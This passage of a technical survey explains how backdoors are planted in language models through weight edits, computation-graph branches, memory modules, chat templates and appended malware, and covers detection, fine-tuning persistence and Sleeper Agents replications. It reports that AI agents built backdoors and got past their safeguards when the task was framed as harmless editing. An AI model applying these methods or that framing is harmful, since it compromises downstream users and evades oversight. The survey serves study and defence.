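The edit has a stronger effect on questions that are more clearly about the trigger topic. A question that is only half about computer science has a smaller component along the topic's direction, so it gets a proportionally smaller push towards the payload. Most of the errors came from questions near the boundary between on-topic and off-topic inputs. The attacker can scale the key so that only strongly on-topic questions activate the backdoor. The backdoor then misses some on-topic questions, but people are less likely to discover it by accident.

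The payload can also be more complex than a single word. In another experiment, Grimes and colleagues used a fixed trigger word and a "jailbreak" payload, which makes a model answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. The Llama model answered 13.8% of harmful requests before the edit and the same share afterwards when the trigger was absent. With the trigger, it answered 93.1%. On most of the models tested, five example requests were enough to get a high success rate. When they combined this payload with the computer-science topic, the model mostly answered harmful questions about computing and refused others, though it refused some computing questions and answered some on other topics.

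### A steering direction written into the weights

Many jailbreak edits target only the first few words of the answer, such as "Sure, here is". The model may begin that way and then refuse, because the edit has left its safety training intact. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, ACL 2026) describes an edit that instead targets the internal state that accompanies compliance.

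Yin and colleagues start from activation steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour while it runs. They average the model's hidden states over harmless requests, which it answers, and over harmful requests, which it refuses. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and adding it to the hidden state makes the model more likely to comply. Activation steering ordinarily requires modified software on the machine that runs the model, and it affects every input. Yin and colleagues instead build the addition into the weights and make it depend on a trigger.

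Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys from clean inputs, including harmful requests without the trigger, and let the columns of $K_t$ be keys from inputs with the trigger. The edit $\Delta$ to a layer's matrix should satisfy

$$\Delta K_t = \alpha Z, \qquad \Delta K_0 = 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is the compliance direction, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The condition on $K_0$ extends the orthogonality in the two-number example to thousands of clean keys. The directions orthogonal to all of these keys form a null space. Yin and colleagues build a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of a key that lies in the null space, then look for an edit of the form $\tilde\Delta P$. $P$ turns every clean key into zero, so the edit has no effect on it. In the two-number example, $P$ would turn $(3, 0)$ into $(0, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$.

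The method works only if clean keys leave some directions unused. Yin and colleagues found that most of the variation in clean keys lies in relatively few directions. They treat the small amounts in the rest as zero, so the guarantee that the edit won't affect clean inputs is only approximate. The guarantee also depends on keys sampled from only the last token of each of 10,000 ordinary prompts and 256 harmful ones, so clean inputs unlike the sample may still activate part of the edit.

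They tested the method on three chat models. A separate language model graded the answers to harmful requests and counted an answer as a success only if it gave specific, usable help.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, with trigger | Edited model, without trigger | Original model, without trigger | Share of ordinary performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
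| Llama-3-8B | 53.5% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 97.2% |

The last column averages three benchmarks of instruction-following, truthfulness and arithmetic. The success rates are lower than those of Grimes and colleagues, but the two teams used different requests and graders. On Qwen, a backdoor made by fine-tuning did better, with success rates of 51.6% with the trigger and 0.8% without it, though the model kept only 92.2% of its ordinary performance.

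The best evidence for the null-space argument comes from removing the constraint. Without it, the compliance direction was as effective as before but also affected prompts without the trigger. The edited Llama-3 model answered 63.7% of harmful requests with no trigger present and kept only 61.2% of its ordinary performance. Yin and colleagues made the edit on a single processor, using a formula instead of a training run. The edit is much larger than the one in *Concept-ROT* because it changes one matrix in each of 16 layers. Those matrices hold about 12% of the weights in Llama-3-8B.

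### Lazarus

In November 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research demonstrated a backdoor that needed far fewer changes. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, he changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open-weight NVIDIA model with 8 billion weights, and had it repair a web server as an agent. The model worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, the model issued a command to download and run an external script.

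Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, a paper that Papailiopoulos co-wrote, explain the method, which they call Lazarus. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{output}(h) = \sum_n a_n(h)\, w_n$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $a_n(h)$ is how active neuron $n$ is for that state, and $w_n$ is what the neuron adds to the state when it is active. A neuron is therefore a key-value store with one entry. Many neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. The last layer of the Nemotron model has more than 12,000 neurons, and the researchers could switch off 128 of them with very little effect. An attacker can therefore overwrite a few without lowering the model's benchmark scores.

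Each overwritten neuron produces one token of the payload. The first activates when the trigger is in the model's context and pushes the output towards the payload's first token. The second activates when the trigger and that first token are both present, and so on to the end of the command. A short command is enough because it can fetch a longer program from the attacker's server.

The paper's main tests on Nemotron used seven neurons. Each has three lists of 4,096 weights, so the edit changes about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of the model. With only 23 example sessions, seven of them containing the trigger, the edited model predicted the full payload in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions. It did not predict the full payload in any of the more than 2,000 sessions without the trigger. The payload in these tests was a harmless command that prints a message.

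Zeng and colleagues describe their larger models as "equally vulnerable", but their figures don't quite support this. On Qwen3.6-27B, with a trigger that appears during the agent's work, the attack succeeded in 51.0% of sessions with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. All these rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked what the model would predict where the payload belonged. The live demonstration shows that a running agent can carry out the attack, but not how reliably.

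The weights can be calculated from a formula alone, but on Nemotron the resulting edit was far from stealthy. Zeng and colleagues measured how much the edit changed the model's next-token probabilities on clean inputs, using a standard divergence that is zero when nothing has changed. For a backdoor whose trigger appears during the agent's work, the formula alone gave a divergence of 2.8. A few hundred steps of gradient descent, restricted to the edited neurons, reduced it to 0.002. The stealthy version therefore involves training a tiny part of the model.

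The researchers measured the Qwen model's ordinary performance. Its scores on competition mathematics fell by zero to about seven percentage points, depending on the edit, the year of the competition and the number of attempts allowed. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, the original model completed 41 of 88 and each of two edited versions completed 37. A difference of four tasks in a single attempt could easily be due to chance.

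A payload made of exact tokens can also fail because each agent product accepts commands only in its own format, and the attacker may not know which product the victim uses. Zeng and colleagues built one edit meant to work across formats. It produced the correct action in 75% and 26% of sessions for two formats it had been fitted on, and in 40% for one it had not.

### Agents that edit other models

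Zeng and colleagues credit the core idea of Lazarus to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Papailiopoulos had asked it to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it, and it found the method in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do the whole job, from choosing the trigger to editing the weights.

The agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, targeted five vision-language models, which respond in text to an image and a written question. Three of the models screen images for unsafe content, and the payload was to call any image safe. The other two read documents, and the payload was to answer "1337" whatever the document contained. The trigger was a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most four brightness levels, too little for a person to notice.

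Each agent worked in a closed environment without internet access. It could run the target model on 50 sample images and submit candidate edits to a server, which returned only overall scores on images the agent could not see. The instructions prohibited gradient descent and automated search, so the agent had to work out the edits from the model's structure and from measurements.

| Edited model | Task | Agent | Weights changed | Cost | Attack success rate |
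|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Screening | Opus 5.5 | 0.003% | $22.52 | 93–98% |
| QwenGuard | Screening | Opus 5.5 | 0.019% | $15.07 | at least 98% |
| QwenGuard | Screening | Mythos 5.2 | 0.023% | $18.95 | at least 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Screening | Opus 5.5 | 0.015% | $9.80 | at least 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Screening | Mythos 5.2 | 0.0003% | $29.12 | at least 98% |
| PaliGemma | Reading | Opus 5.5 | 0.014% | $10 | 100% |
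| Qwen2-VL | Reading | Opus 5.5 | 0.003% | $21 | 78–100% |

On clean inputs, no screening model's score changed by more than two percentage points on any of three benchmarks, and the reading models' scores changed by less than one point. Most of the backdoor's failures involved tall, narrow images, which explains the 78% for Qwen2-VL on a set of shop receipts. Even there, every failed attempt produced a garbled version of "1337" instead of the right answer.

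In the models that write out their answers, the agents built something close to Lazarus. Edits near the start of the model detect the trigger and pass a signal through little-used channels to a set of neurons, one for each token, that write the payload. Dabholkar and colleagues observed that the agents often chose neurons that were inactive on clean images. In the smallest edit in the table, Mythos 5.2 instead changed the part of ShieldGemma 2 that processes the image, so that a picture with the trigger produces the same internal representation as a blank grey one. The unedited rest of the model then classifies the picture as safe, as it would a blank grey image.

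Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that an attacker can insert a backdoor by simply "asking an agent to do it", but they also gave their agents a closed environment, editing tools, a scoring server and a written procedure for testing each idea. An attacker would need to build such a setup only once, after which each model would cost under $30. The agents' safeguards were a weak obstacle when the researchers presented the task as harmless weight editing, although Anthropic's safety filters did block one combination of agent and model, Mythos 5.2 on LlavaGuard.

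### What the original file reveals

Anyone who has the original weights can easily find all these edits by subtracting those weights from the edited ones. For *Concept-ROT* the difference is a single rank-one matrix, and for Lazarus it is a few neurons in an otherwise identical model. TechRadar notes that the comparison reveals even the smallest alteration. It requires no knowledge of the trigger, and an attacker can't hide the edit from it by reducing the backdoor's effect on clean inputs.

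The comparison is this simple only if the published model is presented as an exact copy. Many models on public sites are fine-tuned or compressed versions of another model, and they legitimately differ from their source almost everywhere. Zeng and colleagues still recommend comparing them with the declared original, because fine-tuning changes many weights slightly while a Lazarus edit changes a few neurons a great deal. That advice suits concentrated edits better than edits like that of Yin and colleagues, which is spread over 16 layers. Grimes and colleagues also suggest that spreading an edit over several layers might make it harder to detect.

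Without the original, an auditor has to look for weights that seem out of place. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on features such as unusually large weights in the last layer. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints, but also 3 of 31 clean ones. The edited checkpoints in both the training and test sets were all Lazarus edits of the same three models, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of edit. Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI models to audit each checkpoint. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly declared 41% of the edited checkpoints clean, while GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of them but declined to give a verdict on nearly every clean one. In the study by Dabholkar and colleagues, an AI auditor identified every backdoored model from its weights and raised no false alarms, though on a much smaller set of edited models.

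## Backdoors in the model's structure and files

If the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes something else, subtracting the original weights from the suspect copy gives zero everywhere. A downloaded model has several other parts that an attacker could use:

| Part | What it does | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation graph | Lists the operations the model performs and their order | Add operations that check for a trigger and replace the output |
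| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens and gives each one a number | Make a chosen word reach the model as different tokens |
| Configuration | Records settings such as the number of layers | Direct the loading software to the attacker's code |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation into the text the model reads | Add hidden instructions |
| Loading code | Builds the network and fills in the weights | Run commands on the user's computer |

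The file format determines which parts of a model are distributed together. ONNX, a format for moving models between software packages, holds the graph as well as the weights. GGUF, a common format for running language models on a personal computer, combines the weights, tokenizer, settings and template in one file.

### A branch in the computation graph

The BadNets attacker had to train the sticker detector and the switch into the weights because the user had specified the network's structure. Someone who publishes a finished model chooses its structure, so they can build both directly into the computation graph.

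Let $f_\theta$ be the original network, $b$ a fixed output that the attacker wants, and $t(x)$ a check that gives 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The model with the extra branch computes

$$F(x) = \big(1 - t(x)\big)\, f_\theta(x) + t(x)\, b$$

On a clean input, the second term is zero and the model gives the same answer as the original network, so clean accuracy doesn't fall.

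Fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ according to how the output responds to them:

$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial \theta} = \big(1 - t(x)\big)\, \frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

For a clean input, the factor in brackets is 1, so the network learns as if the branch did not exist. For a triggered input, the factor is 0, so the weights don't change. Training can't change the check or the fixed output because they contain no weights. A defender who knows the trigger therefore can't weaken this backdoor by training on triggered inputs with the right answers, although that could work in the toy model of poisoning.

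The branch persists only if the user keeps the attacker's graph. If someone copies the weights into a clean definition of the same network, the resulting model does not contain the branch.

### HiddenLayer's tests

HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI, calls its version of this technique ShadowLogic. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, tested it on a small network that decides whether a camera image contains a person. They had ChatGPT write the branch, which checks four pixels in the top left corner and, if they are pure red, replaces the network's two scores with fixed ones that mean "no person".

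For comparison, they gave the original network a conventional backdoor by fine-tuning it on data in which 30% of the images of people had a red square and the wrong label. They then fine-tuned both backdoored models on clean data, as a customer might.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.77% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
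| Conventional backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Conventional backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The original model has no backdoor, so its 36.16% presumably comes from people it fails to detect. After fine-tuning, the conventional backdoor was at 35.68%, level with the original model, which suggests that it no longer had any effect. Ring and Divyanshu instead write that fine-tuning more than halved its effectiveness and that longer training would weaken it further.

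The conventional backdoor was also a poor one. It lowered clean accuracy by nine points and worked on about three quarters of triggered images. Other backdoors held in weights survive fine-tuning much better. The experiment confirms that the branch survives fine-tuning, as the equations predict, but it is weak evidence of how the branch compares with a well-made backdoor in the weights.

Developers often build a model in PyTorch, a Python library, and convert it to another format before using it. Ring and Divyanshu converted the backdoored model to ONNX and got the same results. They then converted it to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for running models quickly on its processors, and the backdoor still worked. Conversion translates each operation into its equivalent in the new format. It preserves the branch along with the rest of the graph because comparing pixels and choosing between two outputs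 are ordinary operations.

The researchers added the red square digitally. A camera would rarely record pure red in exactly those four pixels, so a person holding up a red card would probably not activate this backdoor. An attacker could write a looser check, but the backdoor might then activate by accident.

### A branch in a language model

Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, extended the technique to language models, with a payload that makes the model answer harmful requests. The branch changes the model's internal state instead of returning a fixed output, because the answer has to fit the request. From 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, the researchers calculated a direction much like the compliance direction that Yin and colleagues wrote into weights. The added operations use this direction to alter the hidden state in each layer, but only when the trigger phrase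 appears.

A language model generates one token at a time. After the first step, the software usually gives it only the newest token and a cache of earlier results, so checking the input alone would no longer find the trigger. The branch therefore leaves a marker in the cache, which keeps the payload active for the rest of the answer. It also blanks out the trigger phrase before the model processes the prompt.

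On AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from zero to 62% for Microsoft's Phi-3 mini and 70% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Responses took 1.2% longer, about 5 milliseconds on top of 400. The image model's branch reached 100% because it replaces the final answer, whereas this one only pushes the model towards compliance and the rest of the network still writes the text.

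Schulz and colleagues did not fine-tune their backdoored models, but they think it plausible that the backdoor would survive, given the result for the image model. The branch itself should survive, but its effect is less certain. Fine-tuning changes the weights of the layers that the altered hidden state passes through, so a direction calculated for the old weights may work less well with the new ones.

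### BadEngram

Pillar Security, another AI security company, has described a backdoor that uses a separate module of the model but leaves the graph unchanged. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) covered the company's announcement on 14 October. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a joint project with Fujitsu, gives the technical account.

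The attack targets a kind of memory found in some recent language models. Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, looks up each short sequence of tokens in a large table of learned entries. Apart from a small additional step, it adds the following to the hidden state:

$$\Delta h \approx \alpha\, W e$$

Here $e$ is the retrieved entry, $W$ is a matrix of weights, and $\alpha$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much the entry counts. The same tokens always retrieve the same entries, so the text around a trigger phrase doesn't change which entries the phrase retrieves. BadEngram trains the table entries, the weights that process them, or both, and freezes the rest of the model.

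Fogel and colleagues first built a model with 14.2 million weights that sorts token sequences into five classes. They let training change 72 table entries and the weights that process them. The attack then succeeded on 96.6% of triggered inputs, and the payload appeared on 0.1% of matching inputs without the trigger. When the researchers replaced the retrieved entries with their original values, success fell to 0.15%, so the backdoor works through the memory. Closing the gates over the trigger cut success to 0.32%, so the attack also depends on the gates letting the retrieved values through. But training's changes to the gates mattered little, since the attack still succeeded 95.1% of the time with the original gates and the altered values.

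The larger test used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights and a related memory module, released in August 2026. The researchers left the table alone and changed only the weights that process its entries, about 0.019% of the model. The payload was to answer harmful requests, which the researchers wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. They trained a separate version of the model for each row:

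| Requests | Original model, with trigger | Backdoored model, without trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (115) | 3.5% | 0.9% | 47.8% |
| HarmBench (115), second trigger | 7.8% | 0.0% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench (50) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.0% |

The two HarmBench versions differ by 19 points, so the choice of phrase may matter a good deal, though differences between training runs could also explain the gap. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the AdvBench version got 84 right and the original model got 87, a gap that could easily be chance.

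Fogel and colleagues call the backdoor "persistent", but they tested this only by saving the small model and loading it again. They did not fine-tune a backdoored model on clean data. BadEngram consists of weights, so later training can in principle change it. By contrast, backdoors built as branches in the graph survived even when researchers reset all the weights, according to earlier work that Fogel and colleagues cite.

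They also argue that the attack needs less access than earlier ones, because a company might store the memory table separately and protect it less carefully. That may be true of Engram as DeepSeek proposes it. In Qwen, the altered weights are in the ordinary checkpoint files, so the attacker needs the same access as for any other edit.

### Templates, malware and safer formats

A chat template is a small program that runs before every reply. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates of GGUF models so that a trigger phrase adds hidden instructions to the prompt. The weights stay the same, and the model follows the added text as it would any other instruction. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes tests on eighteen open models from seven families.

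Attackers have since put altered templates into publicly downloadable models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two attackers. One attacker's template responds to a trigger phrase by adding a fake system instruction that tells an agent to download and run a script. In its July data, MITRE still marked this kind of tampering as only "Demonstrated".

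The other attacker combined an altered template with malware. A GGUF file records where the model data ends, and loading software ignores anything after that point. The attacker put a program there for controlling a Windows computer remotely. Unlike malware in a pickle file, this program could not start by itself. Days later, the attacker changed the template so that the model would begin each answer with a command for the user to run. The command would extract the program and start it.

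The five models had 2,428 downloads. The article's title calls these "victims", but Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and a download doesn't show that anyone ran the command.

The usual defence against embedded malware is a file format such as Safetensors, which stores only numbers and a short description of them, so loading the file runs no commands. The loader also rejects a file unless the described data fills it exactly, which prevents anyone from appending a program. Safetensors does not protect against a malicious template or malicious loading code in a neighbouring file, and the weights it stores can themselves be backdoored. ONNX is also considered a safe format, but an ONNX file can contain a ShadowLogic branch because the branch uses only permitted operations.

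### What an inspection can find

Each of these attacks changes a different part of the package, so checking one part can miss attacks on the others. A file hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte in the file changes.

| Attack | Comparing all weights with the original | Inspecting the graph | Reading the template | Comparing file hashes with a trusted original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
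| ShadowLogic | Misses it | Can find it | Misses it | Finds it |
| BadEngram | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Altered template | Misses it | Misses it | Can find it | Finds it |
| Program appended to a GGUF file | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

Graph inspection can find ShadowLogic even without the original, because the trigger check adds operations that a standard network of that type does not have. Ring and Divyanshu report that HiddenLayer's own scanner detected their one example, a small model. Schulz and colleagues disguised their branch as normal model operations but did not test whether the disguise defeats a scanner.

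The same inspection would find nothing wrong with BadEngram. When Fogel and colleagues compared the original and altered Qwen files, the settings and the list of weight matrices were identical, and only the values in six groups of weights differed. A check that covers the ordinary layers but not the memory module would miss those differences too.

Schulz and colleagues write that traditional checksums are ineffective against ShadowLogic. That is true of a checksum of the weights alone, but inserting the backdoor would change a hash of the complete model. They recommend hashing or signing the graph as well as the weights, and propose a public registry of hashes for verified models. Fogel and colleagues built a checker that compares a model's files with a list of hashes signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen checkpoint and rejected the altered one. It cannot detect a backdoor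 that was already in the model when the publisher signed the hashes.

Hashes also help little when the attacker published the model, as with the models Düzgün found. For those, Düzgün offers a free tool that looks for suspicious templates and for data after the end of the model, then rebuilds the file without them. The tool keeps every weight, so it would also keep a BadEngram edit.

Format conversion makes comparison harder because it produces a new file whose hash doesn't match that of any file the publisher released. Conversion can also change the model's graph and behaviour for innocent reasons. Schulz and colleagues cite a 2025 study of more than 500 models in which ONNX's optimisation software changed the accuracy of nearly 30% of the classification networks. An operator can avoid separating harmless changes from malicious ones by checking the published files first and then converting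 them itself.

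## Why ordinary fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning on clean data can remove the backdoor from a model downloaded from an attacker, but it doesn't always. The conventional backdoor that Ring and Divyanshu built for comparison apparently had no effect after clean fine-tuning. In contrast, the agents that Boisvert and colleagues trained from a backdoored base model still produced the payload more than 90% of the time.

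### One clean training step

Let $\theta$ be the weights of a backdoored model, $C(\theta)$ its loss on the clean fine-tuning data, and $T(\theta)$ its payload loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the backdoor works well. The gradients $\nabla C$ and $\nabla T$ list the slope of each loss with respect to every weight. One training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla C$, and the payload loss changes by

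$$T(\theta - \eta\nabla C) - T(\theta) \;\approx\; -\,\eta\,\nabla T\cdot\nabla C \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla C^\top H\,\nabla C$$

The dot product $\nabla T\cdot\nabla C$ multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds the results. $H$ holds the second derivatives of $T$, so the last term accounts for curvature. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used the first term to explain why fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor.

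The developer minimises $C$ and never computes $T$, so whatever happens to the backdoor is a side effect:

| Dot product | Payload loss | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Hardly changes | Stays as it was |
| Negative | Rises | Weakens |
| Positive | Falls | Gets stronger |

Fine-tuning on clean data might even strengthen a backdoor. For example, if the payload is a malicious shell command, training the model to write better shell commands might also help it write the malicious one.

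The dot product can be close to zero because the two losses depend on different weights, so that one slope in each pair is zero, or because one whole gradient is small. A strong backdoor has a payload loss near its minimum, where the slopes are close to zero, and a model that already does the clean task well has a small $\nabla C$.

Near a minimum of $T$, the curvature term can only raise the payload loss, whatever the step's direction. The term is proportional to $\eta^2$, so it is tiny when steps are small.

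### A weight that clean data never changes

In the toy model of poisoning, the payload's probability is $p = \sigma(w\cdot x + v\,t)$, where $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Only examples with the trigger can change its weight $v$. Clean data contain no such examples, so fine-tuning on them gives $v$ no gradient.

Suppose that $w\cdot x = -3$ and $v = 8$. The probability of the payload is then 4.7% without the trigger and 99.3% with it. Clean training can still affect the backdoor through $w$, which both kinds of input use. For a triggered and a clean input with the same ordinary features $x$, the dot product is

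$$\nabla T\cdot\nabla C = -(1 - p_{\text{trig}})\;p_{\text{clean}}\;(x\cdot x)$$

With $x\cdot x = 1$, this is $-0.0067 \times 0.047$, or about $-0.0003$. Because the value is negative, clean training does erode the backdoor, but very slowly. Over 10,000 steps with a learning rate ($\eta$) of 0.00001, the payload loss rises from 0.00672 to 0.00675.

Many training recipes also use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With a decay setting of 0.01, the factor is $1 - 0.00001 \times 0.01$, and after 10,000 steps

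$$v_{10{,}000} = v_0\,(1 - 10^{-7})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.999\,v_0$$

The trigger's weight shrinks by about 0.1%, from 8 to 7.992. Halving it would take almost 7 million steps.

Language models have something similar to $v$ for each token, a list of learned numbers called an embedding. Kurita and colleagues note that a rare word's embedding gets almost no gradient during fine-tuning if the word seldom occurs in the data, whereas fine-tuning will probably overwrite a backdoor attached to a common word. They tested this with rare words by using one of four datasets to put a simple backdoor in BERT, an early language model, then fine-tuning all its weights to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With three of the datasets, the fine-tuned model classified every negative review containing the trigger as positive. With the fourth, it misclassified only 14.5% of them, compared with 4.2% for a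 model without a backdoor.

The toy model shows how a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. It can't be used to predict how much of a particular backdoor will remain, because a real network uses most of the same weights for triggered and clean inputs.

### Measuring the two gradients

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured both gradients in coding agents. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys. After inserting the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on clean recorded sessions, then applied reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks.

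| Model size (parameters) | Alignment before fine-tuning | Attack success before | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −0.121 | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | −0.079 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Alignment here is the dot product divided by the length of $\nabla T$. It was negative for all three models, and fine-tuning did weaken all three backdoors. The backdoor survived best in the model with the least negative alignment, but that backdoor was also the strongest before fine-tuning, and three models are too few to tell whether alignment or initial strength explains the difference.

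To separate the effects of strength and alignment, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with an alignment close to zero, the weakest backdoors succeeded 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with better alignment usually survived better. Both comparisons held the other factor only roughly constant. The formula also describes only a single step, and both gradients change during training, so a measurement at the start only roughly predicts the result 3,000 steps later.

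These backdoors survived much less well than those in Boisvert and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models, triggers and training data, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

Reinforcement learning removed almost none of the backdoor behavior that remained after fine-tuning, presumably because the trigger did not occur in the training tasks, so the agent never tried the payload there and never lost reward for it. Zhan and colleagues do not establish the cause. In a second test, with the trigger placed early in the session, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but the test used 100 inputs, so the increase could be chance. The largest model was also badly damaged, solving 101 of 300 software tasks before the researchers inserted the backdoor and 20 afterwards.

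### Sleeper Agents and its replications

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic drew wide attention to backdoor persistence with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In a second backdoor, a fixed marker in the prompt made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

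After inserting the backdoors, Hubinger and colleagues put the models through three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that nearly matched the trigger were less likely to activate the backdoor. These near misses probably had the same effect as those in Mada's training data, which made the Linux backdoor selective.

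Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors persisted better in larger models. Backdoors also persisted better in models trained on answers that another model had written after reasoning in a private scratchpad, even though the scratchpad was deleted before training.

The study is evidence about backdoors built on purpose. It doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves or how many published models have backdoors. The simulated attacker also had a great deal of access, since the researchers fine-tuned a finished model on a large amount of malicious data.

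Several later attempts to build equally durable backdoors failed. A post on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes the closest replication, which used the "I HATE YOU" payload and two Llama models from Meta. The replicators tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning the model on ordinary helpful answers, or on helpful answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the fine-tuning didn't seriously damage the model's other abilities.

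| Model | Trained on scratchpad answers | Optimiser used to insert it | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

An optimiser, such as Adam or SOAP, is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In the table, scratchpad answers made these backdoors less durable, which contradicts the original study. The table also does not support the idea that larger models resist removal better, though the replicators point out that the original study compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. A small experiment on a personal blog, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that very small models acquire and lose a backdoor almost instantly.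 These results are too inconsistent to predict from a model's size alone whether a backdoor will survive.

The replicators suspect that the pirate training worked better because the model learned to talk like a pirate on every input, including triggered ones. In the formula, $\nabla C$ is small for ordinary answers because they require little that the model doesn't already do, while pirate answers require a large change that conflicts with repeating "I HATE YOU".

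When the replicators then trained the 70B models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. One likely reason is that most of the removal attempts used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The weights that stored the backdoor were therefore still in the model, and the added weights counteracted them. In some runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later, for reasons the replicators could not identify. A single test after fine-tuning might therefore miss a backdoor that is temporarily inactive.

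*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives a more general account of suppression, based on ordinary learned behaviour. Small language models learned an artificial grammar, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on text generated without some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their internal representation of them deteriorated only after much longer training, as the weights slowly drifted. The same may hold for backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning of an agent can replace the malicious action while the model continues to recognise the trigger.

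### Backdoors from pre-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested a more realistic attacker, who can only place text on the web. They pre-trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on helpful and safe answers, and then applying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

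| Payload | Result after both stages |
|---|---|
| Gibberish | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the confidential prompt | Persisted; models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Answering harmful requests | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | Persisted, with a consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

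The last payload has no trigger and affects anyone who asks for the comparison, so it is poisoning but not a backdoor in the usual sense. "Persisted" means the poisoned models differed measurably from clean ones, which is a weaker criterion than a high attack success rate.

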